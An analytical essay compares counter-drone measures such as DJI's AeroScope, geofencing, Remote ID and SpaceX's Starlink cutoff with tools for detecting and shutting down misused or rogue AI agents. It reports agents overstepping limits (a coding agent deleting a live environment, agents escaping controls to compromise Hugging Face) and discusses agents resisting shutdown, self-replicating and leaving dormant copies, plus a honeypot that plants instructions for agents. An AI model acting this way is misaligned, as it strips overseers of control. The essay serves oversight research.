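# What Counter-Drone Experience Teaches About Neutralizing Rogue Deployed AI Agents

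## The comparison between misused drones and misused AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions on its own. AI developers sell models, and agents built on them, to a very large number of customers. Most customers use them for ordinary work, but a few use them to do harm, and occasionally an agent does harm that nobody asked for. The developer is an obvious candidate to stop the harm because it knows the system best. Should AI developers build purpose-made tools to detect and disable their own systems after releasing them?

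Some companies have started building disabling tools for AI agents. A disabling tool is anything built to stop a particular agent or drone, from account revocation to a radio jammer. Axios reported in September 2026, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, that OpenAI was working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The person in charge can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It is much less clear whether these tools would work against a capable agent that was trying to keep running. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether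 people can stop a system designed to evade them.

Small drones have a longer record to study than AI agents, and they resemble agents in three ways that matter here. First, they are cheap and easy to get. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, puts them within reach of nearly anyone with a credit card and a data signal. Second, they are numerous. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 on the US register in November 2025, more than half of them registered for commercial use. Third, most of their owners are harmless. CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), advice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, starts from the position that most drone activity is probably lawful and no threat to the sites below.

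The exceptions are serious enough to have created an industry. Paterson and Khalil list two plots that US authorities stopped in 2024, one to fly a drone carrying explosives at the Phoenix Pride parade and one to destroy a power station in Nashville. They also count about 350 drone intrusions over 100 US military installations that year. After weeks of investigation, the authorities could not identify the drones' operators. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories found a dozen dedicated counter-drone systems on sale in 2015. By December 2019, Holland Michel had counted 537 (*Counter-Drone Systems*, 2019).

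Both markets are also concentrated. DJI, a Chinese company, makes around 70 per cent of the world's consumer drones, and a small number of providers run most of the strongest AI models. A tool from one large company could therefore reach a large share of the systems in use. But in both markets, a determined person can avoid the large companies.

### Detect, track, identify, defeat

Counter-drone work has four steps, which official documents order slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) describes one Marine Corps programme as a means of "detecting, identifying, tracking, and defeating drones". Detecting a drone means noticing that something is in the air, usually by radar or by picking up its radio signals. Tracking it means following its position from moment to moment so that a defender can aim at it. Identifying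 it means working out what it is, who is flying it and, if possible, why. Defeating it means ending its flight, or at least its mission.

In practice the steps overlap. Holland Michel explains that a wide-area radar may detect an object first but need a camera to confirm that it is a drone. A person then decides what to do, often quickly. If the equipment can identify a drone at 750 metres and the drone approaches a crowd at 15 metres per second, the team has less than 50 seconds to act. The federal team guarding the 2019 Super Bowl found that it usually didn't need to defeat the drone, because it could locate the pilot and ask them to stop.

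Identification is the difficult step. A camera may show that a drone is carrying something, and electronic sensors can sometimes read its registration number, but neither shows what the pilot intends, and the drone might be stolen.

For the last step, defenders have a wide choice:

- Radio jamming drowns the control link, the connection through which the pilot steers, in noise, and most drones then land or fly home.
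- Satellite-navigation jamming blocks GPS and similar signals, which usually makes the drone hover, land or return.
- Spoofing feeds the drone false control or navigation signals, so that the defender can misdirect it or take it over.
- Hacking gives the defender access to the drone's own communications.
- Dazzling blinds the drone's camera with a strong light.
- A laser burns through part of the airframe.
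- A high-power microwave pulse disables the electronics.
- A net tangles the rotors.
- Guns and missiles shoot the drone down.
- An interceptor drone rams it.

Jamming, spoofing and hacking each exploit something a drone depends on, so they fail against drones that don't depend on it. Russia and Ukraine now fly some drones along pre-programmed routes and steer others through a thin fibre-optic cable, and radio countermeasures do nothing to a drone without a radio link. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, concludes that no single system gives full protection. Its layered alternative combines radars, radio systems and interceptors, and would cost about $74 million for one representative military base.

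The same four steps make sense for an AI agent. Detecting means noticing activity that suggests a harmful agent is at work. Tracking means following it across accounts, sessions and machines. Identifying means establishing which model it runs on, who operates it and whether its task is legitimate. How to defeat it depends on what it needs to operate.

### What an agent needs in order to run

Drones need power, lift, navigation and, usually, a control link. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might spot an AI agent operating beyond human control, gives a comparable list for agents. An agent needs a model, whose trained parameters (its weights) do the reasoning; software that breaks a goal into tasks and calls tools in sequence; and a store of memory. These require computing power, which somebody has to pay for. A very active agent might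 generate five million tokens (fragments of text) a day, at a cost of around $75 by the paper's estimate. To act on the world, an agent also needs network access and credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into email accounts, code repositories or payment systems.

Of these needs, the four that matter most for stopping it are the weights, computing power, credentials and network connection. Different parties control them. A developer can refuse to run its model for a given customer, a cloud company can switch off a rented machine, the issuer of a credential can revoke it, and a network provider can block traffic.

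Revoking an AI agent's credentials has an effect similar to jamming a drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those the agent has passed to sub-agents it launched to do parts of the job. Participating services that have received the revocation then reject requests from the agent and its sub-agents. The agent may still be running, much as a jammed drone may still be hovering, but it cannot complete its task. The weakness is also similar, since revocation cannot stop an agent that can do damage without a valid credential, for instance by breaking into poorly secured systems.

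### Misused agents and rogue agents

A misused AI agent does harm because its operator, the person or organisation running it, wants it to, while a rogue agent does harm that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Bollinger and colleagues give a mundane example of a rogue agent from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, had a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage.

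Whether an agent is misused or rogue determines who will resist the disabling tool. The operator of a misused agent wants it to keep running and will look for ways around whatever the developer does. The operator of a rogue agent generally wants it stopped and will help. In the Amazon case, a reliable off switch and somebody watching closely enough to use it would have solved most of the problem. A rogue agent can be harder to stop if it works against its own shutdown. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic cases along these lines. For accidental loss of control, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. For an AI that intentionally undermines human control, he thinks defenders need a planned series of escalating measures, because the AI adapts.

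Nearly every troublesome drone has a pilot with a purpose, and the closest thing to a rogue drone is a malfunctioning one. No drone on record has formed a plan to avoid being grounded. Evidence about how drone pilots evade countermeasures therefore transfers fairly well to people who misuse AI agents, but much less well to agents that resist on their own.

A misused agent can also escape its operator's control. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. An early attempt, ChaosGPT, whose creator instructed it to cause harm, failed. Even the operator might be unable to recall a more capable agent released this way.

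### Three degrees of maker control

How much a developer can do about either kind depends on how much of the system it still runs. There are three broad cases, each with an example from drones.

In a hosted system, everything important happens on equipment that the maker controls. Delivery drones flown by the company that built them, such as Zipline's, nearly fit this description, because customers order deliveries but the company can ground the aircraft. The AI equivalent is a coding agent that works inside a virtual machine on its developer's servers while the customer watches in a web browser. The developer can see what the agent was doing and can end the session, close the account or withdraw the model.

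Other systems run in the user's hands but still need a service from a maker. One example is a drone piloted over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, although SpaceX made the satellite terminal and not the airframe. Bollinger and colleagues give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as an example among AI agents. It runs on the user's computer and has direct access to the user's files, but all its reasoning takes place on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic refuses its requests, the agent can no longer reason, but any files it has already changed stay changed, and any ordinary program it has started may keep running.

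Finally, sometimes no outside company can disable the system. In 2023 British police arrested a PhD student who, as Paterson and Khalil recount, had used a 3D printer to build "kamikaze" drones for Islamic State. Because the student made the drones, there was no outside manufacturer who could have disabled them. An agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is in much the same position. Bollinger and colleagues observe that such an agent involves no billing relationship and no third party who can see what it is doing. Modifying the model may also weaken the developer's safeguards. They cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of modified open-weight models, with 43.1 million downloads between them, in which the modified models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified originals.

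The trouble a fully independent agent could cause depends partly on its hardware. One software engineer whom the same researchers interviewed called models running on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". That reflects the limits of home computers more than those of open-weight models. Another interviewee estimated that a system near the frontier needs at least eight to sixteen specialised processors, which an operator can rent from a cloud company. That company can then shut the agent down, even though the model's developer cannot.

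The three cases can overlap, since a single operator may use a hosted model for hard problems and a downloaded one for anything the hosted model refuses to do. They are still worth distinguishing, because a disabling tool that is nearly trivial to build for a hosted system may be impossible to build for one that runs without its maker's involvement.

### The argument in six premises

People who favour disabling tools rarely state all their assumptions. The six premises below are a new reconstruction of their case, not a summary of any published argument.

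1. A maker can recognise its own system in use, and can tell misuse from honest use.
2. The maker can stop that system.
3. The stop succeeds often enough to matter.
4. It still works after operators have adapted to it.
5. Harm to bystanders and the risk of abuse stay smaller than the harm prevented.
6. AI agents resemble drones in the respects on which the other five premises depend.

If the first five hold for some class of AI systems, developers have good reason to build disabling tools for that class. The sixth makes evidence about drones relevant to this conclusion. Someone who rejected the comparison entirely could still accept the conclusion, but would have to support it with evidence about AI agents alone, which is still scarce.

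The first premise contains two claims. A developer can label its own model's traffic, but it is much harder to tell whether a request to scan a network for weaknesses comes from a criminal or from the network's owner. A camera operator faces the same difficulty with an unfamiliar drone over a stadium. The second premise depends almost entirely on how much control the developer has over the system. It holds almost automatically for hosted systems and is doubtful for downloaded ones.

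What counts as "often enough" in the third premise depends on the harm. A tool that stops half of all fraudulent agents could be well worth having, but that rate would be inadequate if a single agent getting through could cause a disaster. The fourth premise is separate because a rate measured today may not last. Shaan Shaikh, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described drones and counter-drone defences to The Cipher Brief as "a cat-and-mouse game", and thought technology unlikely to give either side a lasting advantage. If that is right for drones, and if the sixth premise holds here, a developer should expect to keep rebuilding its tools.

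The fifth premise covers mistakes as well as deliberate abuse. A defender can stop the wrong drone, or make the right one fall on someone. The owner of a reliable off switch can also use it against a competitor or a critic, or at a government's demand, and a more reliable switch makes such abuse worse.

The sixth premise has an obvious problem. A drone is one object in one place, and once it has crashed, only the wreckage is left to deal with. An agent is software that can be copied, moved and restarted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its weights, code and running environment, on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that current models can do this under test conditions,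 and concludes that a defender must disable every copy.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems confined to data centres is technically fairly straightforward, but shutting down one that has spread across personal computers would be much harder. Defenders against AI agents also face a problem that counter-drone teams do not. Stopping an agent from operating does not necessarily eliminate it, according to Gruetzemacher, because an adversarial system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices. If defenders lift their restrictions before finding those copies, the agent could start operating again.

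Copying gives limited protection to an agent that relies on a hosted model. An operator can launch a thousand copies, but they all depend on the same developer to run the model, and the developer can refuse them all. Only copies that run on their own copy of the model's weights avoid this control. The developer of a hosted model is therefore better placed to stop misuse than most drone makers, whose products can fly without contacting the manufacturer.

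Agents are also easier to restart than drones, which helps both the people who misuse them and the developers who stop them. An operator who loses one account can open another and resume, whereas a pilot whose drone has been destroyed has to buy or build a new one. But a developer who stops an honest customer's agent by mistake can switch it back on, which isn't possible with a drone that a laser has burned through. The customer may still have lost something, since an agent halted midway through changing a database can leave the data in a worse state than if it had never started.

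## Detectors and flight limits built by the drone maker

DJI is the closest precedent for an AI developer policing its own agents. It built two tools against misuse of its drones. AeroScope was a receiver that let police and airports locate a DJI drone and its pilot. Geofencing was software inside the drone that stopped it from flying in listed areas. DJI no longer makes AeroScope, and in the United States its geofencing now only warns the pilot. Both tools bear on the first premise, that a maker can recognise its own system in use and can tell misuse from honest use. DJI could recognise its drones quite well, but it had no reliable way to tell when they were being misused.

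### How AeroScope worked

DJI launched AeroScope in October 2017. The system broadcast identifying data over the radio link that already connected each drone to its remote controller, so owners did not have to buy or fit anything. According to DJI (2017), each drone sent a registration or serial number along with its location, altitude, speed and direction. A receiver picked up the drone as soon as it powered on and plotted it on a map. Police could then use the number, like a car's number plate, to find the registered owner. The signal also gave the pilot's location, which later became AeroScope's most controversial feature.

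The standard receiver had a range of 10 kilometres, and an expansion raised that to 50, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Denies Throttling Ukrainian Army Drone Tech Amid Rumors* (2022). A drone flying straight at an airport at 15 metres per second takes about 11 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, while a team relying on a camera may have less than one minute of warning.

DJI decided who could use AeroScope. In *Get The Facts*, a series answering its critics, DJI says that pilots could not switch the signal off and that it sold receivers only to authorised users such as airports and prisons. Inside Unmanned Systems' *13 Days in May* describes how a research team at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University also ran AeroScope for 13 days and compared the drone tracks with those of crewed aircraft to see whether drones were flying too close.

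AeroScope could detect only DJI drones, because it decoded a signal that DJI had added to them. At the launch, DJI said other manufacturers could easily broadcast in the same way, but PetaPixel's 2022 list of compatible drones included only DJI series. An airport with a receiver could track the most popular drones well, but drones from other brands and home-built drones would not appear on its map, so a careful attacker would use one of those.

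### AeroScope in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies flew DJI drones and used AeroScope receivers. Ukrainians soon accused the company of favouring Russia. On 10 March a technology entrepreneur, citing unnamed sources, claimed that DJI had restricted the Ukrainian army's receivers while Russia's kept working. sUAS News' *Has DJI throttled Aeroscope in Ukraine?* (2022) reported that DJI's spokesman, Adam Lisberg, called the claim false and said that some units in Ukraine were malfunctioning and that DJI was trying to get them fixed.

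The same month, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, made a separate accusation that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone pilots and strike them. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) reports that DJI called this "complete nonsense". There is little public evidence for the accusation. PetaPixel's *AeroScope Discontinued* repeats the account of a Ukrainian soldier, Volodymyr Demchenko, who said that a mine landed about 30 metres from his team some 30 seconds after their drone came down. His account fits the accusation, but it doesn't show what equipment the attackers used, or whether they had just watched the drone land.

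Fedorov's accusation could be true even if DJI did nothing wrong. A receiver that helps a prison find the person smuggling in phones by drone will also help an army find the person scouting its positions. DJI could choose who bought its receivers, but it had much less control over how buyers used them or who had them five years later.

People could also read the signal without a DJI receiver. DJI had said the signal was encrypted, but DroneXL (2022) reported that the security researcher Kevin Finisterre had proved on 31 March that it was not, and DJI withdrew the claim. DJI later said it had deliberately left the signal unencrypted so that distant receivers could process it easily, and had relied on an obscure proprietary format for protection.

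Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, worked out how DJI's drones encoded their DroneID broadcasts and built a receiver from cheap, widely available radio hardware. It recovered the positions of the drone, its home point and the pilot. They also found that a pilot could disable the broadcast or make it report a false pilot position, although DJI had said users could not turn it off. DJI fixed the 16 security flaws they reported. The receiver was only a demonstration, and Mezha.Media's *DJI has quietly discontinued the AeroScope drone detection system* notes that the researchers had tested it only at distances of 5 to 8 metres, though they expected it to work further away. By then other companies had begun selling receivers.

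During the war, DJI offered to ground all its drones in Ukraine by geofencing the country, which would have stopped Ukrainian reconnaissance as well as Russian. Then, on 26 April 2022, it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but this didn't affect the drones and receivers that people there already owned.

In 2023 DJI encrypted the signal and asked AeroScope customers to upgrade their equipment. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the broadcast, but it also gives the maker more control over who can. An American competitor complained that drones using the new protocol would be invisible to older receivers, and that DJI and the Chinese government could now hide chosen drones. DJI answered that the encryption followed an international standard and that hiding drones made no sense for a company that had pioneered identifying them. Customers who relied on DJI for the key had little way to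 check DJI's answer.

DJI also stopped making AeroScope in 2023, announcing it only in a notice on the product page. DroneDJ's *DJI halts production of its AeroScope drone detection product* quotes two probable reasons from Brendan Schulman, DJI's former vice president for policy, who had presented AeroScope publicly in 2017. He said that DJI had built the feature largely to serve US security interests, yet US security agencies kept attacking the company, and that the US government was introducing its own identification system. Schulman had already left DJI, so this is an informed guess. DroneDJ adds that a growing number of specialist companies were selling alternatives that covered drones from more than one brand.

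If Schulman is right, DJI ended AeroScope for reasons that had little to do with how well it detected drones. A company keeps a voluntary tool only as long as it thinks the tool is worth the trouble. DJI had been accused of complicity in killing civilians because of AeroScope, and the US government had shown little gratitude for the tool.

### Geofences over airports, Iraq and Syria

Geofencing began earlier, in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for small drones. DJI drew its first zones around airports and added more after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. Each drone checked its position against a stored list of zones. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes DJI as saying that a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, one that reached the edge slowed down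 and hovered, and one that got in anyway landed itself. Other zones only produced a warning. DJI could unlock some zones for customers who applied, and its staff reviewed those requests by hand.

In late February 2017 DJI quietly extended this system to large parts of Iraq and Syria, where ISIS fighters had been attaching improvised bombs to commercial drones. Finisterre noticed the new no-fly zones in an update to DJI's app. According to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists*, two zones that went live on 27 February covered all of Mosul, where US-backed Iraqi troops were on the offensive. In VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, Lisberg would not say whether a government had asked for the no-fly zones.

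There is no good evidence that the zones stopped any attacks, and there are reasons to doubt that they stopped many. ISIS built or assembled many of its drones itself, and DJI's software could not affect those. People who used DJI drones could look for a way around the limits. Lisberg conceded to VICE that geofencing was "an advisory system" that DJI had never designed to enforce anything. He added that the company did not want an arms race with everyone who might misuse its drones.

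A market for removing the limits existed by mid-2017. Reagan (2017), in *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature*, describes a Russian company, Coptersafe, that sold modifications for about $350. A spokesperson said that firefighters, emergency services and police had asked for the product because DJI took too long to approve flights. The company had an obvious motive for saying this, but DJI later cited similar delays as a reason for changing its own system.

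Geofencing avoids the hardest part of the first premise, working out who is flying the drone and why, because the software blocks every flight in the zone. This works well over a runway, where hardly anyone has a good reason to fly and those who do can apply for permission. It suited Mosul much less, because journalists had reasons to fly there and Iraqi forces used small drones against ISIS. AI developers take the same shortcut when they refuse a whole category of request, whoever makes it. That is reasonable for instructions on making a nerve agent, which almost no customer needs, but it would be a poor way to handle network scanning, which security staff do every day.

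### Why DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its restricted zones in the United States with Enhanced Warning Zones. A pilot approaching an airport or a prison now sees an alert in the app but can keep flying. DJI (2025) said the change followed similar ones that began in January 2024 in Britain and several EU countries.

DJI's reasons are better than the headlines suggested. In a follow-up post, DJI pointed out that regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory and had chosen instead to hold the operator responsible. DJI's map of airport zones did not always match that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, including some from emergency services, could get instant permission from the FAA to fly near an airport and still have to wait for a DJI employee to unlock the drone. DJI also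 said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, but it gave no data.

Schulman, by now a critic, disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace rules. This is a stronger defence of geofencing than the one Mosul invited. A hobbyist who doesn't realise there is a heliport nearby will not pay $350 to get around a block, so the block stops that person almost as well as perfect enforcement would.

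Critics also pointed to a collision a few days earlier, in which a small DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision is weak evidence for their case, since DJI's geofences were still in force. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, adds that the aircraft appears to have been outside the restricted airspace around the fires. If so, a geofence matching the official boundary would not have helped. He also reports that some suspected DJI of retaliating, because the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a step towards banning its drones. DJI denied any political motive.

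The most useful evidence would be the number of incursions after DJI made the change, but it is missing. ASSURE's FAA-funded *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) predicts more flights into airports, prisons and other protected areas. Its researchers finished collecting data before the change, so this is their judgement rather than a measurement. The prediction seems likely to be right about careless pilots, but it is much less clear that the change made any difference to determined ones.

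### Remote ID, the public successor

DJI justified the change partly by pointing to Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position and the position of its pilot or take-off point. The FAA made it compulsory for most drones, whatever their brand, in September 2023 and began enforcing the rule in March 2024. Ordinary phones can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match a drone's serial number to its registered owner, which it does for police and security agencies on request. Drones may also broadcast a temporary session number instead. The signal has a modest range, which the company that supplied ASSURE's receivers estimates at about 6 kilometres in towns and 13 in the countryside.

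Compliance with Remote ID is poor. FAA figures that ASSURE obtained in April 2025 show the equipment on about 40 per cent of drone registrations. The share is 50 per cent for commercial registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and 31 per cent for recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169). These figures leave out unregistered drones and do not show how many drones actually broadcast in flight.

In December 2025 Rupprecht Law, the practice of the aviation attorney Jonathan Rupprecht, checked a different part of the register, which covers drones with aircraft-style registration numbers. Of 7,459 drones from the four manufacturers he deals with most, 62 per cent appeared not to comply. He chose the manufacturers off the top of his head, so the figure doesn't describe American drones in general. The FAA lets owners of drones without built-in Remote ID attach a separate transmitter, but of the 4,630 drones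 in the count without a recognised built-in number, only 18 had a transmitter on their registration. Rupprecht thinks that most of these owners are unaware of the problem, and that many wrote down the wrong serial number.

Low compliance makes a silent drone hard to interpret. If most registered drones list no Remote ID equipment, a drone that broadcasts nothing is probably an ordinary one. Police may also not be monitoring the broadcasts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drones* (2024) found that the local, state and tribal forces the agency contacted knew little about Remote ID.

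When a drone does broadcast, the information may be false. *TBRD* (2025), which proposes adding authentication to Remote ID, notes that US rules do not require any. A hostile transmitter can therefore report a nonexistent drone or a false position for a real one. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) addresses the danger to other drones, some of which could use the broadcasts to avoid collisions.

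Even accurate drone broadcasts reveal little about why a drone is flying. On 24 July 2024 the FAA closed part of the airspace over Indianapolis for a VIP visit, and ASSURE's receivers picked up two drones inside the closed area. Some of the flying was within 200 metres of the protected site. The researchers had each drone's model, track, height, speed and launch location. They suspected that one was a police drone, because it had a clear view of the site, and were more concerned about the other, which had a poor view. They could not confirm either guess without knowing who had permission to fly there, which drones do not broadcast.

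Anyone who can read an identifying signal can use it, and the maker's limits on who can read it don't last long. Encryption helps, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds the key. Honest operators are also more likely than hostile ones to keep the signal on. None of the figures above measures this directly, because nobody has a list of hostile pilots to check, but a smuggler has a good reason to remove the signal, while an ordinary owner has no reason to interfere with one that the factory switched on. Rupprecht's 18 transmitters suggest, though, that ordinary owners can't be relied on to add one themselves.

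### Identifiers and signed requests for AI agents

The developer of a hosted model starts in a much better position than DJI did. It already has a record of the requests its model handles, each tied to an account, so it does not need a beacon to find its own agents. Other people do need one, because a bank or online shop visited by an agent often can't tell which model is behind it, who is running it, or whom to call if it misbehaves.

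As a remedy, Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would carry an identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information, which might include the system's safety certifications and a contact who can shut it down. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues placed identifiers within a larger set of shared systems. Some would tie an agent to a legally responsible person, and others would let people report incidents or undo an agent's actions.

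Part of this already exists as signed web requests. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, works roughly as follows. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. When its agent contacts a website, the developer's software uses the secret key to sign chosen parts of the request. The website checks the signature against the public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered those parts or signed with a different key. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent, which browses the web on a customer's behalf.

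Signatures fix the worst technical weakness of Remote ID, because an impostor who copies a drone's serial number from its broadcast still can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. A bank's website can also refuse any automated request that lacks a signature it recognises, even when the missing signature proves nothing about the sender, whereas air traffic authorities can't keep a drone that broadcasts no ID out of the sky by ignoring it. But the bank has to be able to tell which requests are automated, so an agent that passes for a human customer gets around the rule.

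Coverage is the larger problem. A developer can sign only requests that leave from its own machines. An agent such as Claude Code sends its web traffic from the operator's computer, and the operator decides whether to sign it. The operator of an open-weight model can also remove any identifying behaviour along with the model's other safeguards. Agent identifiers will therefore probably give good information about the agents that cause the least trouble and little about the rest, as AeroScope did with drones.

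A valid signature also doesn't show intent. A thief using a stolen card and a customer buying shoes can both send the same developer's agent to the same shop, and both signatures will be valid. The identifier is still useful because the shop then knows which developer to complain to. As with the drones at the Super Bowl, finding the person responsible may be enough to end the trouble. The developer can also check what the user told the agent to do, which is information a drone's broadcast doesn't include.

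The Ukrainian experience is a reason to limit what strangers can learn from an agent's identifier. If every website can tell which company an agent works for, a supplier can raise its prices when a rich customer's agent visits, and a hostile government can see which newspaper is reading its records. A session number that only the developer can link to a customer avoids most of this, much as the FAA's session numbers do for pilots, but the developer can still identify the customer.

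### Decoy servers

Identifiers depend on cooperation, so defenders have also looked for ways to recognise agents that do not identify themselves. One is a honeypot, a server that looks vulnerable and exists only to attract intruders. Reworr and Volkov built one for AI agents and described it in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They planted instructions on the server that a language model might follow but a conventional hacking program would ignore. They also timed the replies, since a person usually takes longer than a model to read a screen and type a command. A visitor that followed the planted instructions and answered quickly was probably an AI agent.

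Over about three months they recorded more than eight million hacking attempts and identified eight potential AI agents. The count of agents is two years old, and agents have since become far more capable and common, so it is almost no help in estimating how many are active today. It was also never a full count, because an agent that recognised the planted instructions as a trick and ignored them would have looked like any other visitor.

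A decoy comes closer to revealing intent than any identifier can, because customers have no ordinary reason to visit a server that nobody uses. The visitor might still belong to a security researcher surveying the internet, or be a rogue agent whose operator doesn't know where it has gone. The decoy also can't show which company's model is behind the visit, though the developer of a hosted model could in principle find out. Whatever the agent reads on the decoy has to pass through the developer's servers before the model can respond to it, so a distinctive phrase planted on the decoy would appear in the developer's records, next to the account that sent it. The people who run decoys would have to share their phrases with developers, and developers would have to be willing to search their customers' traffic for them.

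## Cutting off a system that still depends on its maker

The second premise, that the maker can stop a harmful drone or agent, should be easiest to defend for systems that need a continuing service, because the provider can withhold it. Among drones, the best test is Starlink, the satellite service that Russian forces used to steer strike drones until SpaceX cut them off in February 2026. Among AI agents, the best-documented case is OpenAI's shutdown of its own agents in July 2026, after they broke into Hugging Face. Cutting off the service worked both times, but both companies could have done it much earlier.

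### How Russian drones came to depend on Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes reports that emerged in 2024 of Russian troops in occupied Ukraine using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. The soldiers used them to access the internet and relay video from drones. By the end of 2025, they were mounting terminals on the drones.

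The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Starlink extended the range of Russian drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink on board, its pilot could steer it in real time and hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. A faster drone, the BM-35, first flew with Starlink on 15 January 2026 and attacked Kyiv on 26 January. Ukrainian jamming had little effect on the satellite link, but the drones now depended on a service that an American company could withdraw.

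### A speed limit, then a whitelist

DroneXL (2026) reports that after the attack on Kyiv, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, showed SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, evidence that Russian strike drones were using Starlink. SpaceX first imposed a temporary speed limit, above which a terminal lost its connection. Osborne puts the limit at 75 km/h in *SpaceX, Ukraine Unveil Methods To Prevent Russian Drone Starlink Use*, while Kolomychenko puts it at 90 km/h. Both figures are well below the BM-35's speed of 150 to 200 km/h.

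A provider can introduce a speed limit quickly because it doesn't have to know who owns each terminal. But the limit is crude, because it would also disconnect a terminal in a fast car and leave a stationary Russian command post connected.

Cutting off the command post meant telling Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) quotes a volunteer experienced in building internet infrastructure, who said that SpaceX knew exactly where every terminal was. But a terminal's position would not reliably have shown whose it was, because the two armies were often only a few kilometres apart. Account records would have been unreliable too, because Ukrainian units were also using terminals they had never officially activated.

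A whitelist got around this by refusing service to any device not on an approved list. On 2 February, Fedorov announced that the government had adopted one and that only verified and registered terminals would soon work in Ukraine (Euronews, 2026). Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, and civilians through Diia, the government's online portal. SpaceX then disabled the rest.

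The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, while *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates it to 5 February. They are probably describing different stages. Fedorov was still promising the whitelist on 2 February, so 1 February fits the speed limit better, and RBC-Ukraine reports that the blocking of most Russian terminals was complete on 5 February.

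Going by the later date, SpaceX imposed a national cutoff ten days after a drone flew over Kyiv. Those ten days cover only the time after the company and the Ukrainian government had decided to act. Russian troops had already been using the service for about two years.

### What the cutoff did to Russian forces

Both sides described an immediate shock. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, who called it "a disaster" for the Russians and said assaults had stopped in many areas. Andrey Medvedev, a Moscow politician and broadcasting executive, wrote of "a hellish mess". The Russian complaints are the better evidence, since Russians had less reason to publicize a Ukrainian success. But some of the Russian bloggers wanted their government to build its own satellite network, and reports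 of a disaster helped their case.

The cutoff's effect on the fighting is harder to judge. DroneXL reports that Ukraine took more than 300 square kilometres in the following three weeks. According to OSW, Ukraine attacked in the eastern part of Zaporizhzhia on 8 and 9 February. It might have gained ground there even without the cutoff, but it might also have chosen the moment because Russian communications were poor, in which case the cutoff contributed to the gains.

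Russia also hurt its own communications when its internet censor began slowing Telegram on 10 February. Many Russian units used the app to send coordinates and organise air defence. The slowdown makes the three-week figure harder to interpret, although it can't explain trouble that began five days earlier, and Kolomychenko says the authorities agreed to postpone it in the war zone.

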